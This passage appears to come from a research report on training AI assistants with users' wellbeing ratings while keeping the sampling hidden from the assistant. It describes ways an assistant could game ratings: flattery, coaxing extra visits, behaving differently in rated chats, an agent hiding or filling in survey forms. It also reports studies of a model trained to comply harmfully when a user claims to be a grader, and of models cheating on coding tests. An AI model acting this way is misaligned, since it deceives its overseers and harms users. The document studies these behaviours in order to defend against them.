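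The evidence on whether repeated prompts change people's emotions is thin and mixed. Participants in a study of suicidal thoughts, *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, showed no systematic change in positive or negative mood from prompt to prompt, but the standard errors were about ten times the size of the estimates. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* also detected no change, but the study lasted only a week and most participants were undergraduates. It cites studies of two to six weeks that did find reactivity. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, participants became clearer about their own emotions over time, however often the researchers prompted them. The article also warns that people who know which questions are coming may change their feelings or behaviour in anticipation,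 which is another reason to make prompts hard to predict.

A drift that affects every model variant equally does not bias comparisons between them. It would still distort comparisons between months, so the developer should compare variants over the same period, among people who have received similar numbers of prompts. Reactivity should also be weaker in someone who answers monthly than in a research participant who answers several times a day, though these studies did not test such infrequent prompts.

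### A random prompt and a one-hour boost

Suppose a user is awake for 16 hours and chats once a day, and that each chat lifts their mood by 1 point for exactly one hour. A rating at the end of the chat always includes the boost, but a rating at a random waking moment includes it only 1 time in 16, so the boost adds just 0.06 points on average. A boost that fades gradually behaves similarly. For example, one that halves every two hours adds as much to the average random rating as a full-size boost lasting 2.9 hours.

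More generally, if each of n well-spaced chats gives a boost of b points for w hours in a day of T waking hours,

average boost in a random rating = b × n × w ÷ T,

until the boosts cover the whole day.

| Spaced chats per day | Chance that a random prompt catches a boost | Average boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 in 2 | 0.50 |
| 16 | Certain | 1.00 |

A more useful assistant might give no mood boost but bring a lasting benefit of 0.2 points. If the developer asks at the end of each chat, the flattering assistant scores 1.0 and the useful one 0.2. With random prompts and one chat a day, the flattering assistant scores only 0.06, while the useful one still scores 0.2. But if the flattering assistant gets people to come back four times a day, its score rises to 0.25, and it is ahead again. Random timing can therefore reward short visits spread across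 the day more than one long conversation. An assistant could encourage such visits by leaving a question open, suggesting a check-in after lunch, or sending notifications.

A person whose mood is a point higher all day is better off in terms of momentary mood, so the rating should go up. But Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots lifted mood with no discernible gain in psychosocial health, so a developer who cares about life evaluation shouldn't reward presence this heavily.

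Adjusting ratings for the time since the user's last chat, as with delayed ratings, removes most of the reward an assistant gets just for having been used recently. The developer should also record the number of separate visits. If a variant's users visit more often and its ratings are higher only within an hour or two of a chat, the difference probably comes from a short-lived boost after each chat.

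### Drawing the sample after the chat

Random timing concerns when the user answers. The developer must also choose which conversations to ask about, and can do so without giving the assistant any clue:

1. Close the conversation. The developer sets a rule, such as six hours without a message, after which a new message starts a new conversation.
2. Make the draw. A program that the assistant cannot call or read gives every closed conversation the same chance, p, of selection. It uses a fresh random number, because an assistant might learn a formula based on the account number or the time of day.
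3. Send the question. For each selected conversation, the program draws a random delay and contacts the user by a route the assistant cannot see.
4. Store the result separately. The draw and the answer stay out of the assistant's instructions, its memory of the user, and any logs or tools it can read.
5. Remove any marks before training. Rated transcripts must look the same as unrated ones when the assistant trains on them.

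The order of the first two steps matters most, because nobody can leak which conversations are selected if the program has not yet drawn the number that selects them. For assistants that keep a single conversation going for months, the developer can divide the record into stretches and draw among those instead.

### What the hidden draw changes

Let R be the rating a user would give if asked about a particular conversation. Let Z be 1 if the program selects that conversation and 0 if it does not, and suppose for now that everyone who is asked answers. The reward is Z × R ÷ p, so a rating from a 1-in-100 sample counts 100 times over, and an unselected conversation earns zero. Because Z is independent of everything in the conversation and of the rating itself,

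average of (Z × R ÷ p) = (average of Z) × (average of R) ÷ p = p × (average of R) ÷ p = average of R.

The expected reward for any behaviour is therefore the same as if the developer had rated every conversation, so the same behaviour maximises expected reward under hidden sampling and full rating.

If the assistant could see Z, it could learn to be considerate in rated chats and clingy in unrated ones without lowering its score. Ratings would add nothing to the reward when Z = 0, so other parts of the reward, such as engagement, would shape its behaviour in those chats. Because the draw is hidden, the assistant can't guess Z better than chance, so it has no way to write one reply for rated chats and another for unrated ones.

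The same proof shows that hiding which conversations are rated does not deter an assistant from flattering every user. If flattery adds half a point to every rating, using it everywhere raises the expected reward by half a point, whether the developer rates every chat or one in a thousand. To counter gaming that the assistant applies to everyone, the developer still needs a delay, a better question or some other remedy.

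Most developers would train a reward model on the rated conversations instead of using the weighted ratings directly. They wouldn't need the 1/p weights, because a random sample already represents all conversations. Meta's heart data lacked such a sample. But the reward model scores every conversation, so training gives the assistant an incentive to score well in all of them.

### The cost of a small sample

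A low p leaves the average reward unchanged but makes individual rewards far more erratic. If ratings have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the variance of the weighted reward is

σ² ÷ p + μ² × (1 − p) ÷ p.

The second term can be very large, and it doesn't depend on how much users' ratings differ. It arises because a typical rating of 7 becomes either 700 or zero when p is 1%. The developer can remove most of it by subtracting the usual rating, μ, before dividing by p, which gives Z × (R − μ) ÷ p. This lowers every behaviour's expected reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The table assumes a mean rating of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Its last column gives the number of conversations per variant needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference at the 5% significance level, with one conversation per user.

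| Chance of selection, p | Standard deviation of the weighted reward | The same, after subtracting 7 | Conversations needed per variant, after subtracting 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 6,300 |
| 10% | 22 | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| 1% | 72 | 20 | 630,000 |

With the subtraction, every row requires about 6,300 ratings. The last row would otherwise require 8.2 million conversations. When comparing variants, a smaller p therefore requires more conversations, which a popular assistant has plenty of, but the same number of ratings.

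Training directly on weighted ratings makes updates noisier. If each update draws on 1,000 conversations and p is 1%, about ten users' ratings determine its direction. A reward model reduces this noise by pooling ratings from many weeks, but it introduces its own errors, which the assistant can exploit.

### How the secret gets out

The proof requires that nothing the assistant reads can predict selection. Well-meant rules can break this condition. For example, a developer might limit each user to one survey a month to avoid pestering them. If a user then mentions filling in a survey yesterday, the assistant can infer that none of their chats will be selected for weeks. With independent draws, the assistant could infer nothing about the current chat from that remark, and repeat surveys would still be rare. If someone chats daily and p is 1%, they have about a 4% chance of receiving two or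 more requests in a month.

The product can also leak which conversations are rated. If the user answers inside the same app, the answer may end up in the assistant's memory. A developer might run surveys only in the week after a launch, or give consenting users a slightly different set of instructions. Even a small difference in how the system handles a conversation could be a cue if it appears only in rated chats.

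Predictable respondents are harder to deal with, because choosing conversations at random doesn't make the answers a random sample. Some people always respond and others never do, and the assistant may be able to tell them apart by their writing. Suppose the reward also includes engagement, and a clingy style lowers the rating by 0.4 points but adds the equivalent of 0.3 points in engagement. On average, clinginess lowers the reward. But ratings from people who answer half as often as average carry half the weight, so with them clinginess loses 0.2 points and gains 0.3. If the assistant can recognise these people, it would learn to be clingy with them, much as the simulated chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to pick out the 2% of users who were gameable.

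The developer can check for leaks by training a separate model to predict which conversations are selected for rating, using everything the assistant could have read at the time. If the model does better than chance, the selection isn't hidden. The developer can also train a model to predict which users will answer, which will probably be somewhat predictable, to estimate how well the assistant might recognise respondents.

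### What models do with cues about scoring

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* how closely training can tie a model's behaviour to a remark about scoring. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, harmful and ordinary requests, each with and without an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and to give low marks for cautious answers. Training rewarded harmful answers when the paragraph was present and penalised them when it was absent.

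Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and to under 1% without it. Midway through training, however, it had also answered up to a third of the requests harmfully without the paragraph. By the end, the reasoning it wrote before 94% of its harmful answers included the grader's wishes as a reason to comply.

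The team then tried variations on the paragraph. In one, the supposed grader added that he was off duty and that the conversation wasn't being scored. Others reworded the claim or denied it outright. Khursheed and colleagues report that the harmful behaviour carried over to similar openings, and less to openings that negated the original. The off-duty version doesn't cleanly test what a model does when it believes a chat is unscored, because it kept the whole original claim and so gave the model conflicting cues. The result also comes from a single training run that deliberately rewarded the contrast, which a careless wellbeing scheme would do only by accident. Even so, a developer would be wise to keep every statement about scoring, true or false, out of the conversations used for training.

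A developer could instead try to teach the assistant to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, and the study's main experiments give some evidence on whether this works. The team first trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, with rules against gaming evaluations and against acting differently when unobserved, and then trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On test problems that no honest solution could pass, two of these models cheated 52% and 13% of the time, compared with 38% for the model without a constitution. On short writing tasks unlike the coding ones, they cheated only about half as often as that model. Principles of this kind seem to give some protection against cheating on tasks unlike those used in training, but little reliable protection on tasks like those where training rewarded it.

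Telling an AI what is being scored may change its behaviour more than telling it only that it is being evaluated. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up in a game to avoid running over animals. When its researchers told two of Anthropic's models that they were being evaluated, Sonnet's rate of killing animals fell from 19% to 10%, while Haiku's did not change significantly. When they said that the treatment of animals was scored, both rates fell below 1%. This isn't clear evidence that the models were gaming the score, since naming the criterion also told them what their operator wanted. But it points to a limit on secrecy in training. A developer can hide which chats are rated but cannot hide for long what the rating measures, because every update moves the assistant towards whatever raises the rating.

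### What inspection theory adds

Economists have studied similar problems with drivers, students and hospitals. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when an authority should announce what it will inspect. Suppose police can watch ten miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is 50. If they choose the miles at random and keep them secret, the expected fine is 5 per mile. Drivers who gain 3 from speeding on a mile will slow down everywhere. Drivers who gain 8 will speed everywhere, so the police would do better to announce their positions, which at least slows traffic on ten miles. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning difficult need to know exactly what an exam will cover, while a vaguer standard works better for abler students.

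Random inspection fails when the expected penalty is too small. Weighting each rating by 1/p prevents this, because the penalty for a bad rating grows as ratings become rarer. But training systems often cap very large rewards to keep updates stable, which can make the expected penalty too small again. If p is 1 in 1,000, a rating two points below average should count as −2,000. A cap at −100 reduces the expected penalty from 2 points to 0.1, and a modest gain in engagement could outweigh that. A developer using small samples should therefore check how the training system treats extreme values, or use a reward model.

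Police sometimes make up for weak penalties by concentrating their forces. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that random crackdowns, occasional periods of intense surveillance, can be part of an optimal strategy, and they support the theory with Belgian traffic data. A developer has less reason to use crackdowns, because the weights can make the penalty large enough without them. If the assistant could detect a crackdown, it would also learn to behave well only during crackdowns.

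A developer might try hiding the criterion as well as the sample, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to ask about momentary mood or life evaluation. The developer would hope that an assistant that cannot know which will count will look after both. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 recommended keeping the content of civil service exams uncertain so that candidates would study everything. They then work out when it succeeds.

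In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer wants balanced effort but does not know which task is easier. Under a transparent contract that pays the same for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. Under an opaque contract, a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays more. A worker who neglects one task risks it being the one that pays more, so a worker who dislikes risk will do some of both.

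How evenly the worker splits effort between the tasks depends on how much they dislike risk. Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort and a coin toss decides which of the two tasks pays. With strong risk aversion (a coefficient of 10 in the model), the worker puts 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.20 into the harder one. With a coefficient of 1, the split is 0.31 to 0.12. A risk-neutral worker puts 0.50 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one, because such a worker cares only about average pay, which the coin toss doesn't change.

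Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, as a risk-neutral worker does. If mood is easier to raise than life evaluation, choosing which one to reward by coin toss will therefore train the assistant to work on mood, just as weighting them equally would. Ederer and colleagues also prove that a suitable transparent contract beats the coin toss if the employer knows which task is easier. A developer usually knows which measure is easier to raise, and can give mood less weight.

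A developer who still wants balance can make the reward risk-averse by taking the square root of each rating before averaging. An assistant that produces a mood of 9 and a life evaluation of 4 has the same average rating as one that produces 6.5 on both, but with square roots the first scores 2.50 and the second 2.55. The drawbacks are that random noise in people's answers also lowers the score, and changes among unhappy users count for more than equal changes among happy ones.

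Hiding which conversations are rated prevents the assistant from behaving differently in them, because it can't tell them apart from the rest. This holds whether the assistant is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

### Why decoupled approval does not carry over

Flattering users in every chat is still rewarded under all these schemes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed a reinforcement learning method for a closely related problem. They give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and learns to make the user easier to satisfy. Their method stops an action from affecting its own evaluation.

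At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out the first, a, and asks a supervisor to judge the second, k, which it may never carry out. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the judgment. Suppose a tampers with the feedback and adds c(a) points to whatever judgment the supervisor gives. The average update is

average of [(approval of k + c(a)) × (change that makes k more likely)].

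Because a and k are independent, the part due to tampering equals the average of c(a) times the average of the change. The average change is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The part due to tampering is therefore zero, which leaves only the part due to approval.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The positions of movable blocks record the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by pushing the blocks. The researchers measured the share of episodes in which the agent corrupted its feedback.

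| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which rates each action on its overall merits and gives the agent no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The figures are averages of two training runs, and a neural network supplied the approval in place of a person.

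In a chat, the method would mean showing the user one reply and asking them to judge another. If the first reply put them in a good mood, they might judge the second more generously, but they would do so equally for any second reply, so the effect would cancel out when replies are compared. This is a promising way to keep momentary mood from biasing approval clicks.

Unlike approval, a wellbeing rating describes the effect of the conversation that took place, and nobody can say how they feel after a conversation they never had. In the formula, the user's wellbeing depends only on a, so there is no separate approval of k to learn from. The whole rating is treated as c(a) and cancels out, which removes the lasting benefit along with the flattery. Decoupling works by discarding everything the action did to the person giving feedback, but the developer collects wellbeing ratings to measure exactly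 those effects.

A user could instead read an alternative conversation and predict whether it would have left them better off. That would restore the approval of k, but the approval would be a forecast, so it would share the weakness that Liang and colleagues found in ratings given before the outcome. Uesato and colleagues note that people may find it harder to judge actions that were never taken. Their proof also fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for actions of the same kind. For example, if an assistant persuaded a user that constant reassurance is good for them, the user would then approve of reassurance in any reply they were asked to judge.

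## Who asks, and through which channel

Secretly selecting which conversations to rate achieves little if the assistant can read the rating request. The developer therefore has to choose how to send the request as well as when. The channel also affects the answers, because people describe their lives a little differently depending on who is asking.

### Five channels, from the chat window outwards

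| Channel | What the assistant can see or influence | How a rating finds its conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Form in the chat window | The moment of asking, and often the form and the answer | Automatically |
| Notification from the same app | Who keeps notifications on, and perhaps the answer | Automatically, through the account |
| Email or text message | Nothing, unless it has access to the inbox or phone | Through a code in the survey link |
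| Survey firm | Nothing, with the same exception | Through a code that the developer gives the firm |
| Independent research panel | Nothing, with the same exception | Through what members report or the chats they share |

A form in the chat window takes little effort to run and gets quick answers, but the assistant's last reply is still on the screen while the user picks a number. Hiding the form from the assistant doesn't change that. The user may also type "I just gave you a 9", which puts the rating into the conversation.

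The same app can send the rating request as a notification days later, at a random time. Tapping the notification opens the app, where the user may see the assistant's latest message before giving a rating. Only people with notifications on will see the request, and contented users are probably more likely to leave them on. An assistant that persuades its happiest users to keep notifications on would raise its ratings without making anyone feel better.

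An ordinary chatbot has no access to the user's inbox, so asking by email or text message avoids both problems. The message still carries the developer's name, so users know the company is asking about its own product.

A survey firm can ask in its own name, either by contacting users whose details the developer passes on or by questioning its own panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. A general panel contains few users of any one assistant. In surveys of US adults in March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that between 3.0% and 4.4% had used Claude in the past week. At the last survey's figure of 4.3%, a firm would have to screen about 290,000 adults to find the 12,600 users needed to detect a 0.1-point difference between two variants, and it still wouldn't know which variant each person had used.

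Academic researchers can avoid the linking problem by controlling who uses the assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break they turned to other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. A transcript of someone getting help with a spreadsheet doesn't show that they would otherwise have asked a colleague, so only a question from outside the chat could have detected this effect. However, the study compares having an assistant with not having one, while a developer needs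 to compare one version of an assistant with another.

Users can also let researchers link wellbeing ratings to conversations by sharing their chats. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes research at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that used language models to summarise the topics in people's chat histories, then compared the summaries with self-reported wellbeing. People who chatted more often and disclosed more tended to report lower wellbeing, though this doesn't show which caused which. The method doesn't need the developer's help, but it leaves out people who don't want to share their chats.

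### Politeness towards the computer that asks

Reeves and Nass (1996) describe a phone call in which a book's authors ask a reader how they liked it. The reader will probably say it was fine, but might be less generous if someone else called. Reeves and Nass argue that people are polite to computers in the same way.

Nass, Moon and Carney tested whether people rate a computer differently when they give the rating on that same computer, in two experiments published in 1999. In the first, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then judged how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on a different but identical one, and the rest on paper. Those who answered on the same computer judged it more kindly, and their answers varied less. The second experiment found the same with a computer that spoke. Since the group on the other computer also answered on a screen,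 the result can't simply be that people are kinder on a screen than on paper.

These were small experiments with machines very unlike current assistants, and later work limits the finding. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to appease or impress an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014) argues that a virtual interviewer makes people less afraid to disclose things about themselves. This is compatible with the politeness result, which concerns people's judgments of the listener rather than embarrassing facts about themselves. A machine may well get a franker answer to "How lonely have you been?" and a kinder one to "Have I helped you?". A plain web form with no connection to the assistant should encourage frankness without prompting politeness.

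Politeness affects training only if users are more polite to some variants than to others, and they are probably more polite to a warm assistant than to a curt one. If politeness added 0.3 points to the ratings of a warm variant and 0.1 to those of a curt one, the warm variant would gain 0.2 points that don't reflect any benefit to users, as much as the lasting benefit assumed in the earlier examples. Delaying the rating by a week might not help if the assistant still asked for it. There seems to be no test of this with current assistants, but Tourangeau (2001) notes that, according to Nass and colleagues, even the words in a text-based tutoring program can provoke social reactions.

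### Interviewers and forms

Wellbeing surveys of the general public also show differences between channels. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* examines the Global Flourishing Study, which covers 22 countries. In the fifteen countries that used both telephone interviewers and online forms, people tended to report higher wellbeing by telephone. *Comparability of web and telephone survey modes* (2017) matched similar online and telephone respondents in Luxembourg and found that those who answered online were more likely to report low wellbeing.

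Using the UK's Annual Population Survey for 2011–12, Dolan and Kavetsos (2016), in *Happy talk*, found that people reported higher wellbeing over the phone than face to face, so more human contact does not always produce more positive answers. They also found that the factors associated with wellbeing differed between the two channels. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are we underestimating youth well-being?* (2026) found that wellbeing rises with age most clearly in web surveys, while telephone surveys show a very different pattern.

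A developer therefore can't correct for the channel by subtracting a fixed amount, since the right amount depends on who is answering. Using one channel for every variant is safer. If some users never open email and the developer wants to phone people as well, it should choose whom to phone at random, in the same proportion for each variant. A developer that replaces an interviewer with a web form should also expect the average rating to fall, even if the assistant hasn't got worse.

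### Three surveys by one company

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic ran three large surveys at very different distances from its assistant.

The closest example was a set of interviews that Claude conducted. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. In one week of December 2025, 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed list of questions, adapted its follow-ups to the answers, and later sorted the answers into categories. This is the opposite of a separate channel, and at least one participant treated the interviewer and the assistant as the same listener. Describing a strained friendship, this participant, from South Korea, told the interviewer, "I talked more with you [Claude] then", and regretted not having talked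 to the friend.

When the interviewer asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted from it, 81% said yes. Politeness may have raised that figure, but nobody can tell by how much without another interviewer asking the same question. This uncertainty matters little in a study of people's hopes and fears, but would matter a great deal if the answers were used as rewards, because training would then reinforce whatever follow-up questions drew the warmest replies.

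The most distant survey was the first Anthropic Public Record, for which Anthropic (2026) had the firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans online. It covered attitudes to AI, not wellbeing, and relied on self-reported AI use. Its results could be used to track national opinion but not to score individual replies. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. The question wasn't about personal data, but the result is relevant to who should ask for wellbeing ratings, because it suggests that some people would tell a university things they wouldn't tell a developer.

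Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closest to what a developer would need. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched the answers to usage data. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the usage data covered 28 days and that an AI also interviewed participants, so even this study mixed two channels.

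The matching showed almost no relationship between any of the four wellbeing measures and people's active minutes, active days or number of conversations on Claude.ai. What people did with Claude was more informative. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), another Chinese account of the study, people who felt more capable used Claude more for work, were more likely to hand it whole tasks, and received fewer sycophantic replies. The study can't show whether Claude made them feel capable or whether capable people use it differently. But it suggests that to explain wellbeing ratings, a developer would have to link them to the content of conversations, which is much more sensitive than a count of minutes.

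Anthropic wrote its own questions, and Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, as saying it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Answers to questions meant to measure the same thing agreed only moderately (Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect consistency). The psychologist Christopher Ferguson found the results plausible but pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest. That conflict would grow if the ratings also decided which version of the assistant the company released, which is a good reason for someone else to write and send the questions.

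### Outside access and public ratings

Anthropic has also let outsiders study its data. In a pilot it described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages, never the conversations themselves. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish unwelcome results. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections, and Anthropic paid for the analysis runs.

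The pilot shows that an outside body can work with a developer's records without reading them, although Anthropic found the process slow and expensive. Claude did the classifying, and its mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. This weakness would be serious in a wellbeing scheme, because a developer that used such labels to interpret ratings would be relying on the assistant's own model to help evaluate the assistant's work.

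In early results, the Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm. But the group inferred people's feelings from conversations that Claude had helped to write, which is no substitute for asking them through a separate channel.

In The AI Wellbeing Dashboard, amandango proposes that someone outside the AI companies ask users how an interaction felt, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they got what they wanted. A public ranking of AI products would then put pressure on companies to do better. amandango accepts that data over many years would be ideal but hard to get, so proposes a rating after each interaction instead.

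The main strength of this proposal is that no company could choose the questions or hide a bad result. But developers could do little with the totals in training, because the totals aren't linked to transcripts or model variants. The people who download such a tool are also unlikely to be typical users, and if the ranking began to affect sales, it would attract fake ratings. The Dashboard would be more convincing if it verified that each person had used the product and asked for their rating a few days afterward.

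### When the assistant can read the user's email

Personal agents are a harder case. According to Fortune in December 2026, OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, without waiting for a request, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse is a rival product. An agent with this kind of access could interfere with a rating in several ways:

- It could read the invitation and send the user a cheerful message before they open it.
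- It could file the invitation as junk, perhaps more often for users who have been complaining.
- It could fill in the form.

An agent could do this without planning to cheat. If a user said "deal with my inbox", the agent might complete the survey along with everything else. If agents filled in 5% of the forms and gave a 9 where users would have averaged 7, the mean rating would rise by 0.1 points, as much as the difference between variants that the ratings were meant to detect in the earlier calculations. Training would then reinforce the habit, because variants that filled in more forms would score higher.

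Survey firms can't reliably detect answers written by AI. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that answered surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Paid panels are especially vulnerable because anyone can join under a false name and collect the fees. A developer's own users are somewhat safer because each has an account with a history, though that history doesn't show who filled in the form.

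When an AI agent fills in the survey for a user, the effect depends on whose agent it is. Answers from another company's agent add noise that affects randomly assigned variants about equally, but answers from the tested product's own agent are feedback gaming. The developer can do more about the second problem, because software outside the model can remove survey messages before the agent reads the inbox and can block the survey's web address. Telling the agent to ignore the survey would make the problem worse, because it would reveal that a survey exists. For users whose agents have broad access to their computers and phones, the only channel left may be a letter or a call from a person.

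### What makes a channel separate

A channel counts as separate if it meets five conditions:

1. No copy of the assistant can read the invitation, the question or the answer, including later through its memory of the user.
2. The assistant cannot affect whether, when or how the question reaches the user.
3. The assistant cannot answer for the user or help them to answer.
4. Someone other than the assistant writes the question, and users of every variant get the same wording.
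5. The user can tell that whoever is asking is not the assistant.

The first four conditions concern access, and the last concerns politeness. An in-chat form fails the second condition no matter how carefully the developer hides it, because the assistant can end the chat when the user is happy. A text message meets all five conditions for a chatbot but can fail the first three for an agent that reads the user's messages. To check whether an agent has seen the invitations, the developer can put a distinctive nonsense phrase in some of them and have software search the agent's logs for it.

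Meeting these conditions doesn't remove the last-contact effect or lasting influence.

### Linking ratings without telling the developer who answered

To train on wellbeing ratings, someone has to match each rating to a conversation. If the developer does this itself, it will hold a file showing which of its customers are unhappy and what they said to its product. A third party can prevent this by holding the key that connects ratings to accounts. It might be a university or a survey organisation. The procedure could run as follows:

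1. **Enrol.** A page in the account settings, outside any chat, explains the study. Volunteers get a random participation code and use it to register on the key holder's website, where they give a phone number. The developer knows which account has which code, and the key holder knows which code has which phone number.
2. **List the conversations.** Each night the developer sends the key holder a list of the volunteers' closed conversations. Each entry has the participation code, a new random conversation number, the closing time and a letter standing for the model variant. The list contains no text from the chats.
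3. **Draw and ask.** The key holder selects conversations at random, waits for the chosen delay and sends the question. It stores the answer under the conversation number. Because it makes the draw itself, nothing in the developer's systems shows which conversations it chose.
4. **Compare variants.** The key holder reports the average rating for each letter, leaving out groups so small that an average could reveal one person's answer.
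5. **Train in a sealed system.** The developer deposits the transcripts of all the listed conversations, without names or contact details, on computers that the key holder controls. The key holder adds the ratings. The developer's training program runs there, and only the finished reward model leaves.

A developer that only wants to evaluate its assistant can stop after the fourth step, and nobody outside the company receives a transcript. The key holder can also use the closing times to calculate how long before each rating the user last chatted. The developer needs this interval to adjust for leftover mood.

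The assistant and any coding agents built on the same model must have no access to the sealed system. A reward model can memorise unusual passages from its training data, so the key holder should test for this before releasing the model. The finished model can estimate the wellbeing of people who never volunteered. The developer should use those estimates for training and never store them with anyone's account.

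A rating linked to a transcript can reveal a lot about someone's mental health, so it is sensible to treat every rating as health data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and the natural one here is explicit consent. Users must agree to this particular use, not just accept the app's general terms. They must also be able to refuse without losing access to the assistant, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Large-scale use of health data also requires a formal impact assessment beforehand. These rules still apply if the developer replaces names with codes, because transcripts often identify the person who wrote them.

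HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, mostly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so it often won't apply to a chatbot company. Some states have laws that cover part of what HIPAA leaves out. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires separate consent for sharing a consumer's health data, and passing it between the developer and the key holder would count as sharing.

The consent page should say who will ask, which records the key holder will link, and that the ratings will help to train the assistant. For its later interviews, Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and may compare one person's answers across several studies. A wellbeing scheme links individual conversations, so its consent page has to be more specific. The page should also explain that if someone withdraws, the key holder can delete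 their ratings and leave them out of the next reward model, but can't easily remove their influence from a model that the developer has already trained. Since some people will report feeling terrible, every form should give details of a crisis service, whatever rating the person gives.

### Keeping the secret from the assistant but not from users

Users may type anything they know into the chat. It can therefore seem that a developer must withhold information from users to keep it from the assistant, which would rule out informed consent.

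The scheme only has to keep secret which conversations will be rated. No one knows this during a conversation because the key holder hasn't yet made the draw. Users can know everything else, including the purpose of the study, the typical delay, the chance of selection and the name of the organisation that will contact them. The developer can publish the whole procedure, much as the designers of a good encryption system publish how it works and keep only the key secret.

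Some information will still leak. For example, a volunteer might mention having joined the study, and the assistant could then pay that person more attention. Training would do little to reward this if the reward model scores conversations from both volunteers and non-volunteers. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by removing remarks about the study from the transcripts before fitting the reward model. Asking users not to mention the study would be harder to enforce and would make them responsible for keeping the developer's secret.

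People who know that their ratings shape the assistant may use them to influence the company's decisions. Someone who loves a particular variant could overstate their happiness to keep it, and someone angry about a price rise could understate theirs. The consent page can ask people to report how they feel and not what they want the company to do, but some will ignore it. The developer has to accept the resulting error, because the only way to avoid it is to train on people's mental health without telling them.

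## Who answers, and what missing ratings do to the reward

If a key holder sends 1,000 rating requests, it might get 200 answers. A developer can make up for the lost answers by asking more people, but the people who answer may still be happier or less happy than those who don't. An assistant can also affect who answers, which gives it another way to raise its score without helping anyone.

### How many people answer

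Unpaid questions inside an app get the fewest answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a one-tap question that the Chinese company Kuaishou shows under short videos. Kuaishou shows it on only about 0.5% of views because it interrupts people, and so few people tap it that the company gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counts how often 372 users of Google's coding assistant clicked its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied Samsung's support chat, where human agents ended each conversation by asking the customer to fill in a short survey.

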